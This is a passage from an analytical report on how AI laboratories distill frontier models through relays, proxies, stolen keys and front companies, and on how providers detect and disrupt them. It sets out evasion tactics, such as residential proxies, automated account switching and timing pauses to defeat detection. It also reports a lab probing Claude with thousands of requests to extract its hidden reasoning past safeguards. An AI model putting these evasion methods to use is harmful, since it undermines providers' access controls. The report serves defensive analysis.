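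Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought the large uploads could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It couldn't read the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling.

### Why 58 to 1 is not proof of distillation

The simplest kind of distillation should produce a much lower ratio, because the distiller sends a short problem, like the one about the water tank, and wants a long worked answer. Even the baseline campaign, with 2,000 tokens in each direction, would have a ratio of about 1 to 1.

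Programming assistants naturally produce ratios like the one Team Cymru found. Model APIs generally don't remember earlier requests, so the assistant has to send the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose it starts with S tokens of instructions and code, and each of n steps adds g tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes o. Then

total input = n·S + g·n(n − 1)/2

total output = n·o

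With S at 20,000, g at 1,000, o at 500 and n at 20, the assistant sends 590,000 tokens and receives 10,000, a ratio of 59 to 1. The numbers are invented, but a programming task of this size is ordinary. A customer who uploads long documents or images and asks for short summaries would also send far more tokens than they receive.

Distillation could still be part of it. A distiller that uses Claude to grade other models' answers sends long texts and gets back a score. A distiller training a student model to program would collect the kind of repeated conversation in the example, and Anthropic said that Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. The ratio makes simple question-and-answer collection less likely, but it can't show whether a programmer is just working or a laboratory is recording the work.

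The measurement may exaggerate the difference. Internet traffic often takes one route to a server and another back, so an observer can record most of the uploads and miss many of the downloads. The relays' customers uploaded only about twice as much as they downloaded, and the ratio on the Anthropic side should have been similar if the relays had simply forwarded everything. The customers may have been using other models for much of their work, or Team Cymru may have seen only part of Anthropic's replies.

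The amounts are also small for a major campaign. Without compression, 1.4 gigabytes holds at most about 350 million tokens, or 175,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, whereas DeepSeek made more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks in July. The 81 gigabytes sent to Anthropic are less than 1 per cent of what Chinese customers uploaded to the 304 relays, so most of the uploads probably went to other providers or through further intermediaries.

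Team Cymru couldn't tell what the relays were being used for, but Anthropic can, because it has the prompts. Team Cymru gave the affected providers its list of relay addresses, so a provider could look up which accounts used them and check whether those accounts' requests resemble ordinary programming or the repeated templates of a collection campaign.

### Routes that don't need a relay

A laboratory can also get access without buying from this market. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed their own ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The other ways to get access from permitted addresses differ mainly in who holds the evidence.

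| Route | What the provider sees | Where the trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Requests from a cloud company's customer | The cloud company's contract, invoices and logs |
| Aggregator | One large account that serves many people | The aggregator's customer list |
| Foreign subsidiary or front company | A normal business account | Company registers, bank records, staff log-ins |
| Stolen key | A known customer, with unusual use | The victim's bill and the new addresses |
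| Bought records | Nothing at the time of sale | The payment, and the data itself |
| Compromised routers | Ordinary household connections | The infected devices and the servers that control them |

Clouds and aggregators normally charge close to the official price, so a distiller would give up the relay's discount but get the real model and a dependable service. NSA, CISA and FBI name both as routes that the accused companies used. insidejob's *AI Service Proxies*, a copy of an entry in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, adds that commercial relays spread their traffic over several cloud platforms. Each cloud then carries only a fraction of the campaign, and the provider may not be able to tell that the fractions belong together.

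Payment records are less useful when another business pays the provider. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes services that accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund a normal account with the provider. The provider can trace the money only to the service, but it could still treat accounts funded by the same service as related.

**Subsidiaries and front companies.** A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can have a real office and staff, and a business account with a high usage limit. One such account might replace thousands of small ones. Qian writes that Anthropic's ownership rule closed this loophole, but it did so only in the contract. If the provider finds a front company that hides its owner, the distiller loses more than it would with a small account, because a new company with a bank account and a credible history takes months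 to create.

**Stolen keys.** Companies often leave API keys and cloud passwords in files on servers that anyone can reach. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines that searches for these credentials. Its operator's control panel showed a count of 3,811 keys to Amazon's cloud, which sells access to Claude and other models. The count may be unreliable because other figures on the panel contradict each other.

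Relays can also be a source of stolen keys. Black & White Path reports in *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, sent false cloud keys through 428 relays, and 17 took the keys. Most of the 428 were free, so the share may be lower among relays that charge.

Thieves usually test the access they find. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the security company GreyNoise ran a decoy AI system. Two addresses sent tens of thousands of requests to systems like it, many of them trivial questions such as how many states the United States has, apparently to find out which model would answer (TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*). If someone suddenly uses a key to ask such questions from a new network, they are probably not authorized to use it. An allowlist of the customer's own servers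 would stop most of this misuse, and a fixed spending limit would contain the rest. Nobody has publicly tied either operation to a distiller.

A laboratory that buys a relay's records of past exchanges never contacts the provider, so no network control can stop the sale. The relay can also sell the same records to several laboratories. If this trade is large, a provider that counts exchanges will underestimate how many student models are trained on them.

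Some laboratories may be able to make such records from their own customers' work. The Blaze's *America's adversaries are using top American tech* (2026) summarises Anthropic's finding that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The customers included a Chinese police bureau and an IT operator for a Russian government agency. Paying customers thus supply the company with prompts, which Lambert considers one of the hardest things for a distiller to find. Anthropic can see the forwarded requests, but not whether Moonshot or DeepSeek later trained on the answers.

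**Compromised routers.** Governments and security companies say Chinese state hackers send their traffic through other people's home routers. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes one such network, LapDogs, which had infected more than 1,000 devices when researchers first found it in 2025. Cisco's Talos researchers linked it to China with high confidence in July 2026. Four of its control servers then became inactive, and within a month the network was running on new ones.

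Two researchers at Dakota State University found the new servers because the operators had reused a file name. The old and new servers also ran web services on the same unusual ports. The researchers concluded that blocking addresses isn't enough, because the attackers treat addresses as disposable. Their success in finding the servers suggests that habits such as reusing file names and ports are harder to change than addresses.

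The Blaze's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that, according to US prosecutors, a hacking group employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology sold its services to customers including the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* says one part of the group's system turned commercial proxies into an encrypted network for hiding traffic. The United States seized two of the group's platforms in August.

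There is no public evidence that anyone has used these networks for distillation. An intelligence service would have good reason not to use one for millions of exchanges, since the traffic might expose infrastructure it needs for spying. A small collection is more plausible. The 10,750 examples in the Shanghai Jiao Tong set, spread over 1,000 routers, would come to about 11 exchanges per router. The provider would have little evidence of distillation except the timing gap that a residential proxy leaves.

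### Does every barrier create its own market?

Qian argues that access controls create businesses that get around them, because a control makes access more expensive and anyone who can make it cheaper again can profit. China's national firewall led to a VPN industry, and phone checks led to a trade in phone numbers. She says identity checks have done the same, and that AI tools can now fake both documents and live faces.

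She also thinks this causes harm unrelated to China. If someone sells a scan of her face to pass one check, a criminal may later use it to open a bank account. And a provider that sees only a relay can't tell whether the person behind it is a student or a terrorist. A forum post, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, goes further and calls the relay market the natural result of the American bans.

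The argument is well supported for phone numbers, which have a published price in almost every country, but weaker for identity checks. Qian's closest example is the trade in iris scans for Worldcoin, and she gives no price or sales figures for identities that pass Anthropic's check. Anthropic also asks only some users for identification. Qian says she used Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering the check, so many users may not have needed a false identity yet.

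Evasion through relays can create problems for the distiller even when it works. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that buyers can lose their accounts without warning in the middle of complex work, that the seller can read their prompts, and that the model may not be the one they paid for. Four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by publication, for unknown reasons. A laboratory that buys from several relays can tolerate these problems, but it needs staff to test the answers and move the work when a relay fails.

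Relays also have to be visible to find customers, so researchers could scan for their servers, survey their payment methods and record who received the money, which was usually an individual with an Alipay or WeChat account. That gives investigators real names to pursue, but exposure does an operator little harm unless someone acts on it. The payment companies are Chinese, and Qian says Beijing isn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.

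There is less support for the claim that barriers reduce the volume of distillation. Relay customers pay less than the provider's honest customers, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported grew from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million for Alibaba alone between May and July. This growth doesn't prove that the barriers failed, because Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns, and nobody knows how much the laboratories would have collected without barriers.

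The table compares relays' costs to show where an identity check would matter. A relay's cost per dollar of usage is the price of the account, including any false identity, divided by the value of the usage the relay gets before the provider closes the account. The table uses the earlier prices of $0.26 for a phone check and $30 for an identity, and again assumes that a full month of a $200 subscription yields $2,000 of usage.

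| Account | Cost to the relay | Usage before closure | Cost per dollar of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credit, phone check only | $0.26 | $5 | 5 cents |
| Free credit, bought identity | $30 | $5 | $6.00 |
| Subscription, no identity check | $200 | $2,000 | 10 cents |
| Subscription, bought identity | $230 | $2,000 | 11.5 cents |
| Subscription, bought identity, closed after a tenth of the usage | $230 | $200 | $1.15 |

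An identity check before the free credit would make that credit worthless to a relay, even if false identities sold for a third of the assumed price. The same check would barely affect a subscription that lasts all month. But if the provider closed the subscription after about three days of full use, the relay would pay more than the official API price, and the identity would account for only 15 cents of the $1.15. The rest comes from losing the account early, and how early depends on how quickly the provider can recognise what the account is doing.

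## Analysing traffic to link accounts and recognise bulk collection

To close a distiller's accounts early, a provider has to recognise them, and it can't do so from one request. *DistillGuard* (2026), which tests defences against distillation, assumes that a distiller's query looks the same to the provider as anyone else's. A whole account may look ordinary too, so the provider has to find accounts that belong together and then work out what the group is doing.

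The model provider has the account details and prompts. An internet carrier or hosting company sees only encrypted traffic and can't tell which account sent a request, because the API key is encrypted too.

### Joining accounts into clusters

A provider can start by building a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a detail, such as an address, a payment card, a TLS fingerprint, or the timing of bursts of activity. Some shared details are weak evidence of a link, because thousands of strangers use the same VPN server and millions may use the same Python library.

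One simple way to allow for this is to weight each detail by its rarity. If n of the provider's N accounts share a detail, its weight is

w = log₁₀(N / n)

Take a provider with 10 million accounts. A card that five accounts share gets a weight of 6.3, a VPN address with 50,000 accounts gets 2.3, and a fingerprint with 2 million accounts gets 0.7. If the provider joins accounts whose shared details add up to at least 6, the card is enough by itself, while the VPN address and the fingerprint together come to only 3. (Details that a VPN changes together, such as address, apparent country and timing, should count as one.)

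A program then groups accounts that are linked, directly or through other accounts, into clusters. It scores each cluster for signs of bulk collection, such as round-the-clock use, new accounts that immediately run at their usage limits, and narrow, repetitive requests. A person investigates the highest-scoring clusters and should check the links as well as the score, because one mistaken link can put an honest company in the same cluster as a distiller.

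### Ten ordinary accounts

Suppose ten accounts have different names and email addresses, and each sends about 180 maths problems a day over eight hours. Any of them could be a tutoring business. But accounts 1 to 4 share one payment card, and accounts 5 to 7 share another. Accounts 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 have connected from a rented server that no other customer uses. Each of these shared details is rare enough to link accounts by itself, so all ten form one cluster.

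| Measure | One account | All ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges a day | 180 | 1,800 |
| Hours of activity a day | 8 | 24 |
| Exchanges an hour | About 22 while active | 75, day and night |
| Problems that more than one account sent | – | None |

The lack of overlap may be the most informative figure. If ten unrelated tutors drew on the same 10,000 popular problems, they would send about 146 matching pairs a day (45 pairs of accounts, times 180 × 180 / 10,000), whereas a laboratory that divided one list among ten accounts would produce none.

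There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a publisher checking the answers in a new textbook with the work split between departments. An investigator can ask the account holders. A publisher could explain this by email, while ten people who claim to be strangers would find it harder to explain why they share payment cards. The investigator can also look up company records and check whether a banned account ever used the same server.

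Linking accounts also lets weak evidence accumulate. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models the evidence from an account's prompts as

z ≈ ε·√v

where v is the number of exchanges, ε is how far a typical prompt departs from ordinary use, and z is the number of standard deviations between the account and normal traffic. Suppose ε is 0.05 (an invented figure) and the provider investigates at a z of 6. An account with 667 exchanges, the average in the February campaigns, reaches only 1.3. Judged together, 22 such accounts reach 6.

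### How Anthropic identified its campaigns

Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payments and synchronised traffic. It thought the timing suggested load balancing, in which software spreads one job over many accounts to get more done and avoid detection. Anthropic got the researchers' names from request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, but didn't say which fields it used. Moonshot was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and several ways of getting access.

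Since then, Anthropic says, it has tried to attribute a proxy network's activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. Bans did not stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. The banned pool had used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

A move like this also gives the provider evidence, since accounts that suddenly become busy when others close probably share an operator with them. NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused companies automated such switching. A provider could also provoke switching by slowing some accounts at random, then watch which others speed up, a test Khilar proposed in earlier work.

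Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a cluster of linked accounts may belong to a shared supplier rather than a single laboratory. The prompts can help tell the supplier's customers apart. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning between text tags, and a provider could search for that instruction across all its accounts.

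Anthropic also linked accounts in an investigation of biological research. One relay account had a randomly generated email address and connected through American servers. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used, and found more than a dozen unrelated customers behind the account.

The volume of use per account would have been a poor guide in several of these campaigns:

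| Activity | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's customer requests, ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A daily limit low enough to stop Xiaomi would also stop many people who use Claude at work. Alibaba's accounts were busier, but a programmer with automated tools could match them.

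Some laboratories tested their techniques before they began collecting in bulk. One sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider that detects this testing has a chance to act before the bulk collection begins.

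Outsiders can't tell how often these methods link the wrong accounts, because Anthropic gave no error rates when it described the February campaigns.

### The September indicators

The September advisory from the three US agencies lists signs that should prompt a closer look. The left-hand column below combines the signs Help Net Security reports with others from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Each could also come from an honest customer.

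| Indicator | Honest use that could look the same |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A customer-service chatbot |
| New subscriptions that quickly reach maximum use | A programmer who starts a large project on the first day |
| Business-scale volume on an individual subscription | One developer with several coding agents |
| An unusual balance of subscription and API use | A company moving from one to the other |
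| Similar registration or payment details, or coordinated activity | Employees of one company |
| Frequent switching between models | Software that sends easy questions to a cheaper model |
| Thousands to millions of requests on one topic | A test of the model, or a business that reviews contracts |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | A software update or an office move |

Neither Help Net Security nor SecureWorld gives a threshold or an error rate for any indicator, so the provider has to choose its own thresholds. Because few customers are distillers, a loose threshold would mostly flag honest ones.

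Some indicators would still hinder distillers even if every distiller knew about them. An account that imitates a person who sleeps for eight hours has to sit idle for a third of the day, so the distiller needs 50% more accounts to keep up the same rate. Removing identifying metadata, which the agencies say the accused companies do automatically, may also stand out if ordinary software normally includes it.

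### Linking accounts by timing alone

A careful distiller can use a separate card, address and fingerprint for each account. Khilar tested whether the provider could still link the accounts using two timestamps per request, one when it arrives and one when its answer finishes.

The method relies on how collection software usually works. A worker (one running copy of the program) sends a request and waits for the full answer before sending the next, perhaps from another account. If eight workers share 40 accounts, at most eight requests are in progress at once, and when one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy. By contrast, 40 unrelated customers would sometimes all be busy at once and sometimes all be quiet.

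Khilar measures this with a ratio, R, which divides the variance of the group's total activity by the sum of the accounts' separate variances. Unrelated accounts give a ratio of 1. When workers choose accounts at random,

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

where p is the share of time each worker is busy and M is the number of accounts. With workers busy 80 per cent of the time and 40 accounts, R is about 0.2. The provider can also estimate the number of workers. Two requests a second, with four seconds between one worker's requests, means eight workers.

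Linking accounts works best when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Khilar's earlier test of prompts identified only 12 to 31 per cent of a campaign's accounts, though it was rarely wrong about those it flagged. If the provider already knew a fifth of the accounts, request timing could help it find the rest within 20 minutes. For several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, this method ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

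Such a ranking would be less useful to a large provider. The experiments ranked between several hundred and about 3,000 accounts. If a campaign account outranks an unrelated one 95 per cent of the time, an average of 500,000 unrelated accounts out of 10 million will still rank above it. The provider would first have to narrow the set of accounts with other evidence, such as a shared hosting company or similar registration dates.

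Khilar also applied the method to real traffic from Chutes, an AI hosting service. The method correctly classified 10 of 11 artificial groups Khilar had inserted, but also flagged up to 4 per cent of randomly chosen groups. It found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, in which each account had sent almost the same number of requests. These appear to belong to relays that used their accounts in strict rotation. Khilar also tried to find the inserted groups without starting from any known accounts, but this failed.

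A provider can test a suspected link more directly. It uses a secret coin toss to choose which answers to finish a fraction of a second late, then checks whether other accounts' next requests also come later. The delay should not affect unrelated accounts. A 150-millisecond delay made users wait 76 milliseconds longer on average. Random pauses in the distiller's software can hide the effect, but pauses of up to two seconds cut each worker's output by 25 per cent.

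Timing analysis cannot link accounts if each worker keeps to its own, because the group then looks exactly like a set of independent customers. Working this way doesn't reduce a distiller's output if each account has a generous usage limit. In Khilar's tests with tight limits and few workers, it cut output to between 55 and 61 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. If each account therefore produced fewer answers before closing, the cost of a $30 identity would rise from 4.5 cents per exchange to about 7 or 8 cents. With only a 26-cent phone check, the increase would be negligible, so tight limits and timing analysis add a noticeable cost only when accounts are expensive.

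### When a relay mixes its customers

A relay's accounts belong together, but most of their requests may have nothing to do with distillation. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether a provider could detect a distiller's prompts among other people's. Their program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares a batch of 1,500 prompts with past honest traffic by calculating

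d² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within honest traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the two sets are alike, d² is close to zero. The program flags a batch when its d² exceeds nearly all the values from comparing honest batches with each other.

| Distiller's share of the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

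Liu and colleagues' method flagged only 0.3 per cent of honest batches. PRADA, an older method they adapted for comparison, flagged 7.3 per cent of honest batches and caught about 25 per cent of batches in which a tenth of the prompts came from a distiller.

The test may have been easier than a provider's real task. Some comparisons were between Wikipedia text and film reviews or news stories, whereas a distiller that wants Claude's programming skills sends programming tasks, as many honest customers do. The provider also has to know which accounts to combine, because at Moonshot's 56 exchanges per account, filling one batch would take 27 accounts.

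Mixing in ordinary prompts makes distillation less effective. In Khilar's earlier experiments, a small student model was trained on 3,000 answers and tested on school maths problems. Its score rose by 10.4 points when the answers were to problems from a public maths dataset, and by 7.6 points when half the prompts were ordinary user requests. A set made up entirely of real user requests, chosen to favour maths, was the hardest to detect but raised the score by only 2.2 points. A content detector can therefore reduce the distiller's gains even if it catches nobody, by forcing the distiller to send less useful prompts.

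Laboratories with their own customers can avoid some of this loss. Xiaomi replayed users' coding sessions through Claude, so the prompts were ordinary and useful for training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The relay's customers could be writing normal software while MiniMax collected their exchanges with the models. Anthropic's evidence that the relay was meant for this was circumstantial, and rested partly on the fact that the service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

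*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require finding the distiller's accounts. A model normally makes random choices as it writes, so ten accounts that ask similar questions get ten independent answers. The defence links those choices across accounts. Each customer gets the same quality as before, but someone who combines answers from many accounts gets less variety than expected. This could make thinly spread collection less valuable without wrongly accusing anyone.

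### Coding agents and evaluations

A coding agent is a program that uses a model to carry out software tasks, often making many requests per task. A developer whose agents complete 50 tasks a day, with 20 exchanges per task, makes 1,000 exchanges a day, more than the average Alibaba account made at that campaign's peak. The agents may work all night, send similar instructions each time and reach the subscription's limit on the first day.

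Evaluations are even harder to distinguish from distillation. A researcher evaluating a model sends thousands of difficult problems, usually from a published list, asks for full reasoning, and saves every answer. A distiller might send the same list. The only difference may be that the researcher grades the answers while the distiller trains on them, and this happens after the traffic ends. SecureWorld warns that judgements based on behaviour can mistake either activity for the other.

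The agencies suggest altering answers for suspected distillers without telling them, but informing safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes. A provider can do both only if it knows who its evaluators are. Asking evaluators to register large tests in advance would help, though those who want to see what an ordinary customer receives may prefer not to announce a test. An unregistered evaluator could unknowingly publish results for a deliberately weakened model.

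If an account shows no other sign of fraud, temporarily limiting it and asking for an explanation would do less harm than making secret changes, since a business can show a contract or describe its project.

### What Anthropic's October figures add

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the defences include a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, as well as bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

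The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The fall may be smaller for other kinds of data. A distiller could still collect final answers and working code, which are also useful for training.

A provider also can't easily count the data taken by distillers it fails to detect. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of data that Anthropic could see and 10 that it couldn't. If the visible amount fell to 5 while the hidden amount rose to 30, Anthropic would see a 95 per cent fall, but the true fall would be 68 per cent.

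Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If the rate applies to accounts, a provider with 10 million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. If it applies to requests, a programmer who makes 3,000 requests a month could have up to three wrongly blocked. The false-positive rate does not measure how many distillers go undetected.

Fast detection could raise the distiller's costs considerably. Khilar quotes Anthropic saying that its classifiers often ban an account less than two hours after it joins a campaign. At the Alibaba campaign's peak rate, an account would make about 71 exchanges in two hours. A $30 identity would then add 42 cents to each exchange, nearly nine times the baseline token price, while a 26-cent phone check would add less than half a cent.

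Charging for blocked requests also raises the distiller's costs. If the provider blocks nine requests out of ten and charges only for the blocked requests' input, the baseline cost of each answer rises from 4.8 cents to 12 cents. If it blocks 99 out of 100, the cost rises to 84 cents. A relay that pays with stolen cards would avoid most of this cost, and the card's owner or the provider would bear the loss.

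### What a carrier can learn from encrypted traffic

Providers often stream an answer, sending a few tokens at a time as the model generates them. Encryption hides the words but not their approximate length. A carrier can therefore record the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets, and a program can learn which sequences tend to go with which subjects.

Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in a 2025 attack called Whisper Leak. They trained programs to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions, using only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Across 28 models, the programs often scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers considered a harder case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target subject. For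 many models, every alarm was still correct, but the programs found only 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random amounts of filler to their streamed answers to disguise packet sizes. The researchers also tested sending tokens in groups and inserting dummy packets. Each measure reduced the programs' accuracy, but none removed the leak.

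This is a serious privacy problem, but a poor way to find distillers. If a student and a distiller both send the water-tank problem, their packets can look the same, because they differ in what they do with the answer. A distiller can also request the whole answer at once instead of word by word, and then the carrier sees only the total size and the delay.

An intermediary makes the carrier's task even harder. A VPN can carry a laboratory's requests and its other internet traffic in one encrypted stream. To trace requests through a relay, an observer would have to match the timing of traffic on both sides, and the provider's filler would make matching by size less reliable.

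A carrier or hosting company can still notice a server that receives connections from many Chinese addresses and exchanges large amounts of data with an AI provider, as Team Cymru did with its flow data. But the carrier or host needs the AI provider's help to learn what the requests were for.

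## Acting against hosts, domains and routes

An AI provider can close a relay's accounts by itself, but it needs someone else to switch off the relay's server, take away its web address or stop traffic from reaching it. The table lists the measures from narrowest to broadest, with approximate times.

| Measure | Who can take it | How long it takes | What else it can break | How the target recovers |
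|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the hosting company | Anyone can send one; the host decides | Hours to weeks | Other uses of the same server | Rents another server |
| Domain seizure | A court or the police, through the company that runs the domain registry | Weeks to months | Other services under the same name | Registers a new name |
| Disruption of a proxy network | Large technology companies, courts and police | Months to prepare, days to take effect | Apps that contain the proxy's code | Buys capacity from competitors |
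| Discarding traffic to an address | The host, or a carrier on the route | Minutes, once it decides | Everything else at the address | Moves to a new address |
| Refusing a network's routes | The networks it connects to | Minutes, once they decide | At least 256 addresses, often thousands | Buys a connection elsewhere |
| Ending interconnection | Carriers, usually because a regulator orders it | Months or years | Ordinary traffic between two countries | Sends traffic through a third country |

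### Asking the host

A useful notice includes the server's address, the times of the suspicious traffic and evidence that the server is a relay. The host knows who rents the server and can switch it off in minutes.

An honest host might reasonably decline to act against a relay. The relay breaks the AI provider's terms, but the host never agreed to those terms and can't read the prompts to check the accusation. Evidence of stolen keys or payment cards would give the host a much better reason to act than evidence of resale alone.

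Other hosts act only when someone compels them. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, examined aurologic, a German firm that connects many smaller hosting companies to the internet. Aurologic forwards complaints to the customer and may cut off the address if the customer doesn't resolve the problem within 24 hours. Its chief executive told journalists in 2024 that he would act only after formal contact from the authorities, because removing every suspect customer would eventually leave him with no sales. He denies that aurologic has a considerable history of serving criminal hosts. The servers in that dispute mostly controlled malware, so a complaint about a relay would probably get even less attention.

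Even a cooperative host has to be very fast. If each relay server lasts t hours before the host removes it, and the operator needs r hours to replace it, then

share of time the relay works = t / (t + r)

If the operator takes three hours to replace a server, which is in keeping with Qian's account of the market, and the host removes each server after 24 hours, the relay would work 89 per cent of the time. The host would have to remove each new server within an hour to get that below 25 per cent. An operator with a spare server already running would lose almost no time.

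Removing a relay server also warns its operator, so a provider still using the server's address to find linked accounts may want the host to delay the removal.

GitHub could remove the page that hosts the most common relay software. That would make the software harder for new operators to find, but Markovic reports that users have already copied the project more than 8,000 times.

### Taking away the name

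Customers usually reach a relay through a domain name. Their software looks up the name in the domain name system, a directory that returns the server's current IP address. An operator who loses a server can point the name to a replacement, and customers may not notice. If the operator loses the name, every customer has to find the new name and change a setting.

A registry manages all the domain names with a particular ending. An American company runs the registry for .com, so a US court can order the company to redirect a .com name whose owner lives in China. The court has no comparable power over the registry for .cn.

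Microsoft used this kind of order against people who resold stolen access to AI models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customer credentials that had leaked onto public websites, used them to get into accounts, altered the AI services and sold access to others. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January, members began blaming each other in online chats, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and it had also identified two people in the United States.

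This was a good result for an investigation that began without named suspects. But Microsoft offered only the group's reaction as evidence of disruption, and gave no figures for how much stolen access remained on sale. The group's customers mostly wanted sexual images of celebrities, so we can't infer from this case how quickly a laboratory with several suppliers would recover.

Getting a court order can take months, according to Sezaneh Seymour, who studied civil takedowns for the Center for Strategic & International Studies and is quoted in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026). She recommends a specialised court for such cases. Google had carried out only a handful of takedowns, and Microsoft several more.

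Seizing a domain can also harm legitimate users who share it. In 2014, Microsoft took control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company that let customers create their own addresses under them. Microsoft was targeting malware operators but knocked many legitimate customers offline. This risk is lower when a relay has its own domain.

### What remained of two proxy networks

Unlike a relay, a residential proxy network depends on millions of household devices contacting the operator's control servers for instructions. The devices find those servers through domain names built into the proxy software. If a court takes those names away from the operator, the devices may no longer be able to receive customers' traffic.

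Google used this method in January 2026 against IPIDEA, a China-based network that also sold access under brands such as 922 Proxy and Luna Proxy. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026), Google took down domains that controlled the devices or advertised the service, and Android began warning users about apps that contained IPIDEA's code and removing them. Google had found over 600 such apps.

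IPIDEA's network shrank by about 40 per cent, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. The network company Lumen saw an average of 8.5 million devices a day contact IPIDEA's servers before the disruption and around 5 million afterwards. Uren cites a much larger figure, a Wall Street Journal forecast that Google's actions would remove more than nine million Android devices. Lumen made its count within days, probably before Android had removed most of the apps, so the final loss may have been greater than 40 per cent.

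But IPIDEA's customers didn't necessarily need those particular devices. *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from their competitors and resell it. Google concluded that it would have to target several connected networks at once.

Google's next target was NetNut, a proxy network owned by the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum Technologies. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, about two weeks after security firms published evidence connecting it to at least two million compromised devices (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). NetNut was the third large proxy network taken down in 2026, after IPIDEA in January and SocksEscort in March (LeMagIT, *Démantèlements de proxys résidentiels*).

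Layer3 Intel, which tracks proxy networks, had been counting about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour. Its *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) reports that the number fell by more than 99 per cent in roughly 60 hours. Layer3 Intel then checked whether the addresses reappeared on other networks within 14 days, and repeated the check from a date in June, before the takedown, to allow for the normal turnover of household addresses.

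| Last seen on NetNut | Found on other networks, June comparison | Found on other networks after the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days earlier | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days earlier | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days earlier | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days earlier | 37.1% | 35.2% |

If the June rates had held, about 18 million of NetNut's recent addresses would have reappeared. Layer3 Intel found 16.9 million, about 6 per cent fewer. The June column shows that several networks were already renting out the same addresses, which helps explain why the effect was so small. NetNut's customers could still reach most of the same homes through another seller.

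These are one company's unreviewed measurements, and a different device in the same home could make an address reappear. The measurements agree with Google's own account of operators buying from each other, but they can't establish Layer3 Intel's claim that Google chooses its targets to protect its search results from scraping.

Any rise in proxy prices would hardly matter to a distiller, because bandwidth is a small part of its costs. A takedown could help more by forcing many of the distiller's accounts to change networks in the same few days. If the provider knew the date in advance, it could look for accounts that moved together.

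### How a route spreads

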